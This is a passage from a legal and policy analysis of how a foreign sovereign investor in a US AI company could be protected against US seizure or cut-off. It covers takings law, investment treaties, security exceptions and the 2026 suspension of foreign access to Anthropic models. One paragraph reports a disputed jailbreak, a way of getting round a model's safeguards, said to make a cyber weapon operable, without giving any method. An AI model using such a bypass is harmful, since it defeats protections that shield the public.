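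Congress can repeal its own promises. American courts presume that a statute states current policy and doesn't create a contract, so shareholders who relied on a statute usually have no claim if Congress repeals it. The Constitution forbids states from passing laws that impair contracts, but this ban doesn't apply to Congress.

### What H would have to pay for

Even if H has promised nothing, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. An unpaid owner can sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

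Foreigners can use this protection. In 1931 the Supreme Court allowed a Russian shipping company to claim just compensation after the United States requisitioned its contracts for two ships in 1917. P's position as a government is less certain because the amendment refers to "private property". The Court has applied the amendment to land belonging to an American city, but has not decided whether it covers a foreign state's shares. P would be safer holding its shares through a separately incorporated fund. The fund would have to show that P's own courts let Americans sue P's government, since a federal statute makes this a condition for foreign claimants.

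Just compensation normally means fair market value on the date of the taking. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in November 2026, and 5% of that is $70 billion. Courts measure what the owner has lost, so P would get no share of any extra military or economic value that C had for H. P might also struggle to recover its losses if months of threats had driven down the share price before the takeover.

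H may be able to gain control for far less. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent trust holds a class of stock that elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and a company owned by the seven founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Neither class carries any right to profits. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests the government could take only these shares. A court would probably value them at more than zero, since control is worth something, but perhaps at far less than the whole company. Porcaro thought this risk might be missing from Anthropic's warnings to investors.

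If H did this to C, P would still own its 5%, so it would have to argue that the takeover amounted to a taking of its shares. Courts decide such claims by weighing the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Porcaro thinks shareholders would have a better case if the government shut the company down than if it kept running the business much as before. Their case might also be weaker because the company had warned them that its trust could act against their financial interests. That last point seems less persuasive, since a warning about independent trustees would not lead investors to expect a takeover by the US Army. Porcaro calls the approach novel and expects a court might be sceptical.

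The Fifth Amendment protects P much less as a customer. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for 1918, and a firm called Omnia lost a contract to buy some of that steel below the market price. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that Omnia was owed nothing, because the government had taken the steel and only incidentally frustrated the contract. If H reserves C's models for its own agencies, it would probably owe P nothing for the lost supply contract. P could not count on damages from C either, because the Defense Production Act protects companies from liability for failures that result from obeying orders under it.

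Taxes are another gap, because courts almost never treat a tax as a taking. H could therefore use a special levy on C to collect much of what it would have to pay for if it nationalised C. P can get protection against such a levy only through a promise.

### A contract that Congress can break only at a price

A contract with the United States can outlast a change in the law, as the savings bank crisis of the 1980s showed. Hundreds of savings banks were failing, and regulators encouraged healthy banks to take over the insolvent ones. In return, the buyers could count towards their legally required capital an accounting entry called supervisory goodwill, roughly the amount by which the failed bank's debts exceeded its assets. Congress ended this treatment in August 1989. Several buyers then fell short of their capital requirements, and regulators seized some of them.

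In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government had to pay damages for breach of contract. Courts require unmistakable language before they conclude that a government has surrendered its power to legislate. Justice Souter's lead opinion found that this requirement did not apply because the government had agreed to bear the cost of a change in the rules, not to keep the rules the same. Such an agreement leaves Congress free to act.

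H and C could write a contract along the same lines. The United States would promise to pay shareholders according to an agreed formula if it took control of C, removed their voting rights or imposed a special tax. Congress should authorise the contract, because an official cannot bind the government without legal authority. P's fund should also sign it, because normally only the parties to a contract can sue on it. After a takeover, C's new managers would be unlikely to sue the government that had appointed them.

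Another defence protects the government from contract claims over laws that are "public and general". In 1925 the Supreme Court rejected a claim by a buyer of government silk who had lost money when the wartime railway administration embargoed silk shipments, because the embargo applied to everyone. The savings banks overcame this defence largely because the 1989 statute targeted the kind of bargains they had made with the government. A takeover of C alone would look similarly targeted, but a law halting all frontier training probably would not.

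Winning can also take many years. Glendale Federal, one of the three banks in *Winstar*, was awarded $909 million in 1999. An appeals court set the award aside, and the bank ended up with $381 million in 2004, fifteen years after Congress broke the agreement. The Court of Federal Claims can award money for a broken contract, but it could not order the government to give C back.

### When Congress overrides a treaty

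In American courts, a treaty and a federal statute rank equally, and the later one prevails if they conflict. Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer living in San Francisco, left to visit China in 1887 with an American certificate entitling him to return. Congress cancelled all such certificates a week before his ship arrived back in October 1888. The Supreme Court accepted that the new law contradicted treaties with China but still upheld his exclusion.

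If Congress nationalises an AI company despite a treaty with another state, an American judge will apply the statute. Judges try to read statutes consistently with treaties, so vague wording in the statute might protect the other state. In 1988 a federal judge refused to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the United Nations under a new anti-terrorism law, because Congress had not clearly said it meant to override the treaty on the UN headquarters. The other state may not be able to rely on its treaty in court at all, since many treaties create no rights that a litigant can use in American courts unless Congress passes a law to implement them.

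The treaty still binds H and P after the override. P keeps its international claim and can take it to any tribunal that H agreed to in advance. The Fifth Amendment's protection also survives, because Congress cannot repeal the Constitution by statute.

### Whose loss is it?

International law generally treats harm to a company as the company's loss and not its shareholders'. The leading case concerned Barcelona Traction, a company incorporated in Toronto that supplied electricity in Catalonia. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and its Spanish assets passed to a rival. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who it claimed held 88% of the shares. In 1970 the ICJ rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. It held that the right to protect the company belonged to Canada, where the company was incorporated, though Canada had given up on the case years before.

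The rule is even harsher for P because C is incorporated in H, so the only state entitled to protect C would be the one that had taken it over. Some lawyers argue for an exception in this situation. In 2007, in a case about a Guinean businessman's companies in Congo, the ICJ declined to recognise a general exception. It left open a narrower one for cases where a state requires foreigners to incorporate locally before they can do business there.

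The rule does not stop P from suing over its own rights as a shareholder, such as its votes, dividends and ownership of the shares. If H takes over C by cancelling or confiscating P's 5%, it injures P directly. If H instead seizes C's data centres and models, leaving P with shares in an empty company, the loss belongs to C.

Modern investment treaties fill much of this gap by listing shares as a protected investment and letting the investor bring its own claim through investor–state arbitration. CMS, an American company that owned 29% of an Argentine gas pipeline operator, won $133 million from Argentina in 2005 over measures directed at the operator. The United States argues that under its own treaties a minority shareholder can recover only for direct injuries, such as losing its voting rights, and tribunals have disagreed on the point. P should settle the question in the text.

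Investment treaties normally require that an expropriation serve a public purpose, follow due process, avoid discrimination and come with prompt compensation at market value. They also entitle foreign investors to fair treatment, and tribunals are more likely to find a breach if an official gave the investor a specific assurance. So an informal pledge to P's fund can have some legal value if an investment treaty already exists.

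P's protection depends heavily on which country P is. The United States has about forty bilateral investment treaties, mostly with developing countries and former communist states, and several trade agreements with similar investment chapters. Most of the governments with the most money to invest in AI have neither kind of agreement with the United States.

| If P is | Treaty with the United States | Who can claim against the United States |
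|---|---|---|
| Singapore, South Korea or Chile | Trade agreement with an investment chapter | The investor, before an arbitral tribunal |
| Poland, Turkey, Argentina or Ukraine | Bilateral investment treaty | The investor, before an arbitral tribunal |
| Australia or Canada | Trade agreement without investor–state arbitration between the two countries | The government, before a panel |
| Japan, Germany or the Netherlands | Commercial treaty of the 1950s that protects property | The government, before the ICJ |
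| United Kingdom, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar or China | No comparable treaty | Nobody, without new consent from Washington |

These differences already affect Anthropic's shareholders. GIC, Singapore's sovereign fund, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, both took part in the company's February 2026 funding round. If the United States seized their shares, GIC could go to arbitration, but MGX would have to sue in American courts unless it had invested through a company in a country with a suitable treaty.

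If H were China, P would be more likely to have a treaty to rely on, because China has around a hundred. Many of the early treaties let an investor arbitrate only the amount of compensation, so P might have no tribunal to decide whether the takeover was lawful.

### When the investor is itself a government

A sovereign wealth fund manages investments for a state, so H could object that P is not the private investor that arbitration was designed for. The treaty may rule out this objection if it defines "investor" to include the state itself, as the American agreements with Singapore and South Korea do.

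A state-owned company may also have trouble bringing a claim under the arbitration rules. Many tribunals sit under the 1965 convention that created ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, for disputes between a state and a national of another state. In 1972 Aron Broches, the convention's principal drafter, proposed that a state-owned company should qualify as such a national unless it was acting as its government's agent or performing an essentially governmental function. Tribunals still use this test and apply it to the company's role in the particular investment. In 2017 one tribunal allowed a Chinese state-owned builder to sue Yemen over an airport terminal in Sana'a because the company had worked as an ordinary commercial contractor.

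Bostrom wants governments to buy shares partly to gain a say in how AGI develops. But if P's foreign ministry tells the fund how to vote on model releases, H can argue that the fund is an instrument of foreign policy and therefore fails the test. A fund that seeks profits and votes independently has a stronger legal claim but gives P less influence. P could avoid the problem by choosing other arbitration rules, such as those of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, which do not require the claimant to be a national of another state.

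An investment tribunal would not restore P's seat at the shareholders' meeting. Under recent American agreements, a tribunal may order the return of property, but the state can always choose to pay damages instead.

### The Bank for International Settlements

The closest precedent for a treaty-backed assurance of autonomy is the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. Seven governments agreed to set it up in January 1930, initially to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War. They made it a company limited by shares. Central banks subscribed most of the capital, and private investors bought some of the Belgian, French and American shares.

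Switzerland, the bank's host country, signed a convention with Germany, Belgium, France, Britain, Italy and Japan. Switzerland promised to grant the bank a charter with the force of law, and not to repeal or amend that charter without the other governments' agreement. The charter protected the bank's property from expropriation, requisition, seizure and confiscation, in peace and in war, and exempted the bank from a range of Swiss taxes. If Switzerland and another signatory disagreed about the convention, they had to take the dispute to an arbitral tribunal.

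These terms include most of what Bostrom wants from the United States. They also let the other governments bring their own claims before a tribunal. Switzerland has kept its commitments, and the bank is still based in Basel.

The private shareholders lost their shares anyway, because the bank itself forced them out. By 2000 they held about 14% of the capital, but the central banks held the votes attached to their shares. In January 2001 the central banks changed the bank's statutes to exclude private owners and compulsorily bought back some 72,600 shares at 16,000 Swiss francs each, well above their stock market price.

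Some of the former owners brought claims before the tribunal that the 1930 agreements had provided for. In November 2002 it ruled that the buyback was lawful but the price was too low. It held that each owner was entitled to a proportionate share of the bank's net assets, less a discount of 30%. In September 2003 it fixed the price at 23,977.56 francs a share, almost 50% more than the bank had paid, plus interest. The increase totalled about 580 million francs across all the recalled shares.

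The tribunal's speed is encouraging for P. The shareholders got a decision in under three years, compared with fifteen for Glendale Federal. But they did not recover their shares, and the treaty's protection against the host did not cover actions by the bank's own controlling members. C's foreign shareholders could face the same problem if H lawfully acquired the controlling shares and used C's own procedures to force out the minority. An assurance should therefore cover forced buybacks by the company as well as seizures by the state.

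P should also avoid the tribunal's pricing method. The BIS's net assets were worth more than its stock market value, but an AI company's value comes mainly from expected profits. A formula based on assets could therefore give P only a fraction of the market price.

The comparison is too favorable to H in one respect. Switzerland was a small neutral country hosting a bank that belonged to much stronger powers, and it had little to gain and much to lose by seizing the bank. The United States would have a stronger motive to seize the company it hosted, because the company might give it a decisive advantage over every other party to the treaty.

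### Suing the company over its mission

Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. Such a suit would not require H to have promised anything. It would be a poor response to H's takeover of C, but it might seem a promising response to breach one, in which C trains a model that P thinks dangerous.

Delaware's ownership threshold for such suits is a serious obstacle only while the company is unlisted. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, the required 2% stake would cost $28 billion. Once the shares trade on an exchange, a $2 million holding is enough. Anthropic applied to list on Nasdaq in October 2026, and if the listing goes ahead, almost any government could afford to qualify.

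Succeeding on the substance of the claim is much harder. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must balance this against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that Delaware courts defer to directors on how to strike this balance if the directors decide carefully and without conflicts of interest. The affected people cannot sue unless they own shares. Such purposes have rarely been litigated, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

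C's directors would only need to show that they had considered the danger and concluded that humanity would be better off if a careful company trained the model first. Several AI companies already argue this publicly, and a Delaware judge is very unlikely to call it irrational.

P might do better with a claim available against the directors of any Delaware company. Directors may not knowingly make their company break the law, even for profit, and courts do not defer to them if they do. If H had written the training limit into a domestic statute, P could sue C's directors for deliberately exceeding it. The claim fails if H never passed the statute, or if it gave C an exemption, because the treaty itself binds only states.

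Either suit would be on C's behalf, so any damages would go to C. P would instead want an order to stop. If P sued in the United States, it would also lose its immunity from counterclaims arising from the same events.

Votes are a weak alternative. In a company with Anthropic's structure, an investor with 5% of the ordinary shares would have roughly 2.5% of the general vote, because the founders' share carries just over half. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The trust is the body most likely to sympathise with P's safety concerns. The Harvard chapter reports that, according to Anthropic's lawyers, groups of shareholders can sue the trustees if they have held a large enough stake for long enough, but it points out that shareholders have little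 reason to sue trustees for tolerating something unsafe but profitable.

### Could the promise make AI more dangerous?

The stronger the assurance, the more H risks by intervening when C's work becomes dangerous. If stopping C would expose H to claims over a company worth $1.4 trillion, H's lawyers may advise it to wait for better evidence, and by then it could be too late. OGI leaves H free to halt dangerous work, but such a general reservation does not settle whether H would owe compensation for doing so.

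Governments have paid for safety decisions before. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations early. The Swedish utility Vattenfall began an investment arbitration, German companies sued at home, and in 2021 Germany agreed to pay four companies a total of about €2.4 billion. The claims did not stop Germany from acting, but New Zealand was more cautious. It announced plain packaging for cigarettes in 2013 but delayed the law while Philip Morris was pursuing a claim against Australia over a similar law. Australia won in 2015, and New Zealand then went ahead. A delay of a few years may be tolerable in tobacco policy, but even a few months could defeat the purpose of stopping a training run.

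Recent investment treaties reduce the risk by stating that, except in rare circumstances, non-discriminatory measures to protect public health and safety are not expropriation. This test is hard to apply to AI. In the version of OGI with a single AGI company, every rule on AGI applies to that company alone, so nobody can compare its treatment with a competitor's. A ban on special taxes has the same problem, because a tax on AGI profits may be a reasonable general policy and still fall on only one taxpayer. A fixed maximum tax rate would be clearer than a ban on discrimination.

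A better test would separate stopping C from taking what C has. American law has long drawn a similar distinction. When Kansas banned alcohol, a brewer named Peter Mugler lost most of the value of his brewery, and the Supreme Court held in 1887 that the state owed him nothing because it had only prohibited a harmful use of the property. Under an assurance written this way, H could halt a run, lock up the weights and put inspectors in the building without paying. It would have to pay, or be in breach, if it used the model itself, gave it to a favoured competitor or transferred C's shares. A government acting purely for safety would give up little by accepting this rule, because it does not need the dangerous model.

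The test is not perfect, because in an emergency H might have to take temporary control of C to stop it, or use C's model to defend against a stolen copy. The assurance could allow this for a limited period, say ninety days, if an independent technical panel confirmed the danger soon afterwards. It should also state that a treaty limiting training prevails over the assurance, and that nobody receives compensation for profits that depended on breaking the limit. Otherwise P could demand that H stop C and then claim compensation for the resulting fall in the value of its shares.

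H might also invoke a security exception to avoid the promise altogether. If the treaty let H decide for itself when the exception applied, even a careful definition of safety regulation would not help P.

### What P could recover in breach two

If Congress authorises the takeover of C and pays every shareholder the market price, H may have done nothing wrong to P as an investor, provided it gave no specific assurance. The Fifth Amendment allows takings for public use with compensation, and investment treaties also allow them if H does not discriminate. If C were worth $1.4 trillion, P would receive about $70 billion and could dispute the amount, but it would lose its influence over C and any claim to its models.

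A treaty-based assurance of autonomy would make even a fully paid takeover unlawful. P could demand the return of its shares and an end to H's control if the treaty gave a tribunal the power to order them. No ordinary investment treaty goes this far. H would probably still offer money, but P could bargain for more than the market price, or for continued access, because it could legally refuse the offer.

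H is more likely to underpay, or to expel foreign shareholders and leave American ones in place. Such discrimination would breach most investment treaties. A Singaporean fund could take the dispute to arbitration, though it would have to give up any damages claim over the same measure in American courts. An Emirati fund would depend on those courts unless its government had negotiated better recourse when the fund invested. The best time to negotiate recourse is before the investment, in the same deal in which H seeks P's capital, land or electricity.

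Money for the shares would not restore P's hospitals' access to the models. P could write a service guarantee into the same treaty, with a minimum notice period before any cut-off and a duty to keep existing models running during that time. H would give up much less by promising notice than by promising permanent access, so P has a better chance of getting it, and even six months would let a hospital move its systems to another model.

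## Does a claim of national security defeat these remedies?

Foreign users of Anthropic's two most advanced models lost access without warning. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived by letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

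*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reportedly told officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

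The order relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls their use against every foreigner in the world unprecedented. The firm also points to three opinions between 2009 and 2014 in which the department treated remote use of software as something other than an export. Fable's users receive its answers but not the model itself. The government could respond that rivals can train their own models on enough of those answers, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this possibility makes access an export.

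Allies lost access along with everyone else. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union lost Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. On 26 June the department let a list of trusted organisations, all American, use Mythos again, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

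The government could do the same again. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June order turned a supposedly voluntary scheme for checking new models into a licensing system, because other developers saw what might happen if they refused. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the administration had still not published the scheme. It was therefore unclear which models the scheme covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

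### Did an affected state have a claim?

Probably not. The United States had not promised Britain or the EU access to these models, and no general rule of international law obliges a country to share its technology. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict export bans on goods, but someone who uses a model over the internet is not obviously importing a good. The WTO's agreement on services mainly protects foreign companies that sell services, whereas these governments lost a service they were buying. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) classes the order as "certainly harmful", but that rating concerns its effect on trade, not its legality.

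Foreign shareholders had a hardly stronger claim, because they kept their shares and an interruption of less than three weeks is far too short to count as expropriation.

Customers could sue in American courts. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, did so on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The export control statute exempts the department's decisions from most ordinary judicial review, so a claimant has to show that the department acted outside the statute or violated the Constitution.

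American judges sometimes reject security claims. In late August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down the Pentagon's separate decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the evidence for the label "slim". Lin wrote that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" (quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). But Anthropic won by relying on its constitutional rights, and a foreign government could not count on having any.

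P could ask C to challenge such orders on its behalf. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions that Microsoft has promised its European customers that it will go to court if any government orders it to suspend their services. Anthropic had made no such promise, and it obeyed the June order while saying it disagreed.

### Who judges whether security is at stake?

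If H had promised P access in a treaty, P would have a claim. H would probably answer it with a security exception, a clause that frees a state from its obligations where its essential security interests are at stake. Such clauses are common in trade and investment treaties, and the Council of Europe's AI convention goes further by excluding most national security activity.

Many security exceptions in treaties are modelled on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on trade in goods that the WTO now administers. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The words "it considers" plainly give the state a say over what is necessary,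 but lawyers disagree about whether they also let it decide that an emergency exists.

The United States argues that the state alone decides both. Governments know things about threats that they cannot reveal to a panel of trade lawyers, and they answer to their own citizens if they misjudge a threat. An early GATT dispute also supports this argument. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export licensing aimed at the Soviet bloc, and the GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. One delegate said that every country must be the last judge of its own security.

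On the other hand, the list of situations in Article XXI would be pointless if a state could decide that any measure it liked fell under one of them. The American negotiators themselves said in 1947 that they did not want an exception broad enough to shelter commercial measures. Their worry was reasonable, since in 1975 Sweden restricted shoe imports on the ground that it needed a domestic shoe industry in case of war.

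The ICJ has treated the wording as decisive. The 1956 commercial treaty between the United States and Nicaragua allowed measures "necessary" for essential security, but did not include the words "it considers". The Court therefore held in 1986 that it could judge necessity for itself, and found that the American trade embargo had not been necessary. Even when a treaty does include those words, a court may still be able to review some of what the state did. In 2008 the ICJ ruled on France's refusal to give Djibouti a criminal file, under a treaty that let France refuse if it considered its essential interests to be at risk. The Court said it could still check that France had acted in good faith. It also found that France had broken a separate duty to give reasons. Commerce's letter to Anthropic would probably not have met that duty.

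### The WTO rulings

The first WTO panel ruling on Article XXI came in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail on their way to Central Asia, and it argued, with American support, that the panel could not examine its reasons. The panel disagreed, holding that a panel decides for itself whether there is an emergency in international relations. It took this to mean armed conflict (open or latent), heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. In such an emergency, the state can largely define its own security interests and choose its response, but it must do so in good faith, and the measure must have at least a plausible connection to the emergency. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine clearly qualified as an emergency.

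A 2020 case between Qatar and Saudi Arabia showed that a state can fail the plausibility test even in a real emergency. Saudi Arabia had cut off relations with Qatar, and the panel accepted that this explained rules that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. It did not accept that security explained Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate channel that was stealing the broadcaster's programmes.

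The United States lost more heavily in December 2022, when panels ruled on the tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that President Trump had imposed in 2018. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had each challenged them. The United States said that cheap imports, at a time of excess steelmaking capacity worldwide, were weakening industries its armed forces needed. The panels found that the situation was not grave enough to be an emergency in international relations.

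The Biden administration rejected the rulings, repeated that the WTO had no authority to review a member's security decisions, and said it would not remove the tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to an appeals body that had no members, so the rulings never took effect. President Trump raised both tariffs to 50% in 2025.

The June order against Anthropic would be a close case under the standard in *Traffic in Transit*. A flaw in a company's software is not an emergency in international relations, but the rivalry between the United States and China might be. The US could plausibly say that it had to exclude Britain as well because Anthropic could not distinguish between foreign nationalities. That explanation is much weaker after 26 June, because the department was by then approving named organisations and could have included British hospitals or the EU's cybersecurity agency, but it chose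 only American ones.

### Investment tribunals

Investors have had more success against security defences, though results vary even on the same facts. Argentina cited its 2001 economic collapse as a defence in several cases under its investment treaty with the United States. The tribunal in the CMS case rejected this defence, but a year later another tribunal excused Argentina from paying the American company LG&E for losses during about seventeen months of the crisis.

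The best comparison concerns a satellite contract in India. In 2005 the commercial arm of the Indian space agency agreed to lease satellite capacity to Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders. The government cancelled the deal in 2011 after a cabinet committee decided that the armed forces and other public services needed the radio spectrum. Two groups of shareholders brought claims under different treaties:

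- Mauritian investors relied on a treaty that exempted any action "directed to" the protection of essential security. In 2016 a majority of the tribunal held that this covered 60% of the spectrum, the part set aside for military and paramilitary use. India had to pay only for the other 40%, and the award in 2020 came to about $111 million plus interest.
- Deutsche Telekom, which held about a fifth of Devas, relied on a German treaty that exempted measures only "to the extent necessary". In 2017 its tribunal rejected the defence completely, because India had mixed military needs with civilian ones and had not shown that it had to cancel the contract. India owed the company about $93 million plus interest.

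P's rights in breach two would depend on similar details. American treaties since the 1990s have generally copied the phrase "it considers necessary", and some go further. Under a footnote in the agreement with South Korea, if a government invokes the security exception, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". In 2024 a tribunal applied the same footnote in the agreement with Colombia and dismissed American investors' claims over a confiscated property development.

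| If P is | Who judges necessity under its treaty with the United States |
|---|---|
| South Korea | The United States alone; the tribunal must accept its claim |
| Singapore, Chile, Australia or Canada | The United States, perhaps subject to a check for good faith |
| Poland, Turkey, Argentina or Ukraine | An arbitral tribunal |
| Japan, Germany or the Netherlands | The ICJ, under wording like that of the Nicaragua treaty |

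Some of the United States' closest partners therefore have the weakest protection. A Singaporean fund can start arbitration over the seizure of C, but H may be able to end it by invoking security. A Polish fund, covered by an older treaty, could make H prove its security claim.

It is also unsettled whether a valid exception cancels the duty to pay compensation. In 2021 a tribunal held that Colombia could rely on an environmental exception to protect a high-altitude wetland but could still owe compensation to a Canadian mining company. Both Canada and Colombia had argued against that reading. P should specify whether compensation is due when an exception applies, rather than leave the question to a tribunal.

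### Nexperia

A government can also take control of a company without taking its shares. Nexperia, which makes simple but essential chips, is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The government feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, would move technology and production out of Europe. The order required Nexperia to get permission for a year before moving assets or making major changes to its business or staff.

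The next day, some of Nexperia's managers went to the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam court that handles disputes about how companies are run. They alleged that Zhang had made Nexperia order far more silicon wafers than it needed from another company he controlled. The court suspended Zhang and, after a hearing, placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a custodian.

China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which left carmakers short of chips. The minister suspended the order on 19 November, but Wingtech did not regain control because the court's measures remained in place. Wingtech appealed against those measures to the Dutch Supreme Court and gave notice of a dispute under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of Nexperia and kept Zhang suspended and the shares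 in custody.

Wingtech's position would be awkward for P. Wingtech still owns the company, so the Netherlands can argue that it has expropriated nothing, and a court imposed the remaining restrictions because of alleged mismanagement rather than national security. H could combine a security order and a lawsuit against C in the same way. An assurance of autonomy should therefore cover any loss of votes or control that lasts longer than a fixed period, whichever branch of H's government causes it.

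### Drafting the exception

P's best protection would be a treaty with no security exception. Switzerland accepted something close to this in 1930, when it promised not to interfere with the Bank for International Settlements in war or in peace. H could still plead necessity under general international law, but it would have to show that breaking the promise was the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. Hungary tried this defence over the Danube dam and failed. H would give up a great deal by agreeing to such a treaty. If its intelligence services learned that spies were about to steal C's best model, H might have to choose between breaking the treaty and waiting for proof. No American president is likely to sign such a promise about a technology this important to the military.

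A reviewable exception would let H act first and defend itself later. As the Indian awards show, an exception for measures "necessary" to security would protect P more than one for measures "directed to" it. The treaty could also require H to give written reasons within a few days. How H reached its decision would then matter. India could at least cite a decision by a cabinet committee on security. By contrast, S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the June order and that none had needed to.

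H would mainly object that it might have to show secret intelligence to foreign arbitrators. Closed hearings and arbitrators with security clearance would reduce this problem, but H could not be sure that a tribunal would assess a threat the way H's own agencies did. The United States has rejected WTO review of its national security claims for decades, even in a dispute about steel.

The third option is to let H judge its own security but make it pay whenever it uses the exception. The United States took a partly similar position in the WTO cases. It said that a member hurt by a security measure could still bring a "non-violation" claim, which seeks an adjustment for lost trade benefits without calling the measure unlawful or requiring its withdrawal. H would not have to reveal any intelligence. It would also take on little new liability for P's shares, because the Fifth Amendment already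 requires payment if H takes them for its own use. The new cost would be compensation for lost access. H might refuse, arguing that no government should have to pay foreigners for protecting its own people, or that a large bill could make officials hesitate in an emergency. A fixed formula, such as a refund of prepayments plus P's costs of switching to another model, would keep the bill predictable.

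H also has a commercial reason to offer something. An industry source warned in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI after the June order. Those customers could use Chinese open models instead. According to an analysis in Lawfare, these account for roughly 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

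### What would each clause do in breach two?

A security argument justifies some parts of H's takeover of C better than others. H can plausibly say that it must control C's laboratories to protect the model from spies. It would have trouble explaining why it must cancel P's 5% stake, since the shares give P no access to the model's weights. If the security exception is reviewable, P would therefore have a strong claim for the shares even if it lost on control.

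The service to P's hospitals is an intermediate case. H might need C's computing power for its own defence, or fear that attackers would reach the model through P's networks. P could reply that a restricted version would meet the second concern. A tribunal applying a "necessary" test would have to consider that alternative. If the test required only a plausible connection to security, the tribunal probably would not consider it, and P would lose.

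Under a clause that requires payment, P would not have to win any of these arguments, but it would receive money instead of the model. P would be better off with a clause that combined suspension, notice and payment. H could suspend access on its own judgment for thirty days, which would have covered the whole of the June order. After that, H would have to restore the service or give P the promised notice period, and pay P if it cut access off sooner. H could still act in an emergency, but P's hospitals would have to be able to manage for a month without C's models.

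## Can a breach be proved and judged in time?

P would have little trouble proving breach two, because H cannot take over a leading company in secret. Breach one is much harder to prove. C trains its model inside guarded buildings and keeps the records itself, and H has little reason to hand them over. P also needs a decision before C finishes training. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the history of arms control to argue that detecting a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied is too late to serve as a warning.

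### What P has to show

Under a treaty that caps computing power, P has to show that someone used a particular set of chips, that the chips were within H's jurisdiction, and that the computation exceeded the limit. P has to prove the purpose of the computation only if the treaty makes purpose relevant, and the draft by Scher and colleagues removes that burden by presuming a purpose. If H promised only due diligence, P must also show what H knew.

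The ICJ has no fixed standard of proof, but it requires stronger evidence for graver accusations. It also makes some allowance for a state that cannot obtain the evidence. In the 1949 case about the mines in Albanian waters, Britain could not prove who had laid them. The Court let Britain rely on inferences because Albania controlled the area, and concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, since it watched the strait closely. P could argue similarly from chip deliveries, electricity use and H's silence. But the Court also said that such inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt, and heavy electricity use has many innocent explanations.

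### Which methods could supply the evidence?

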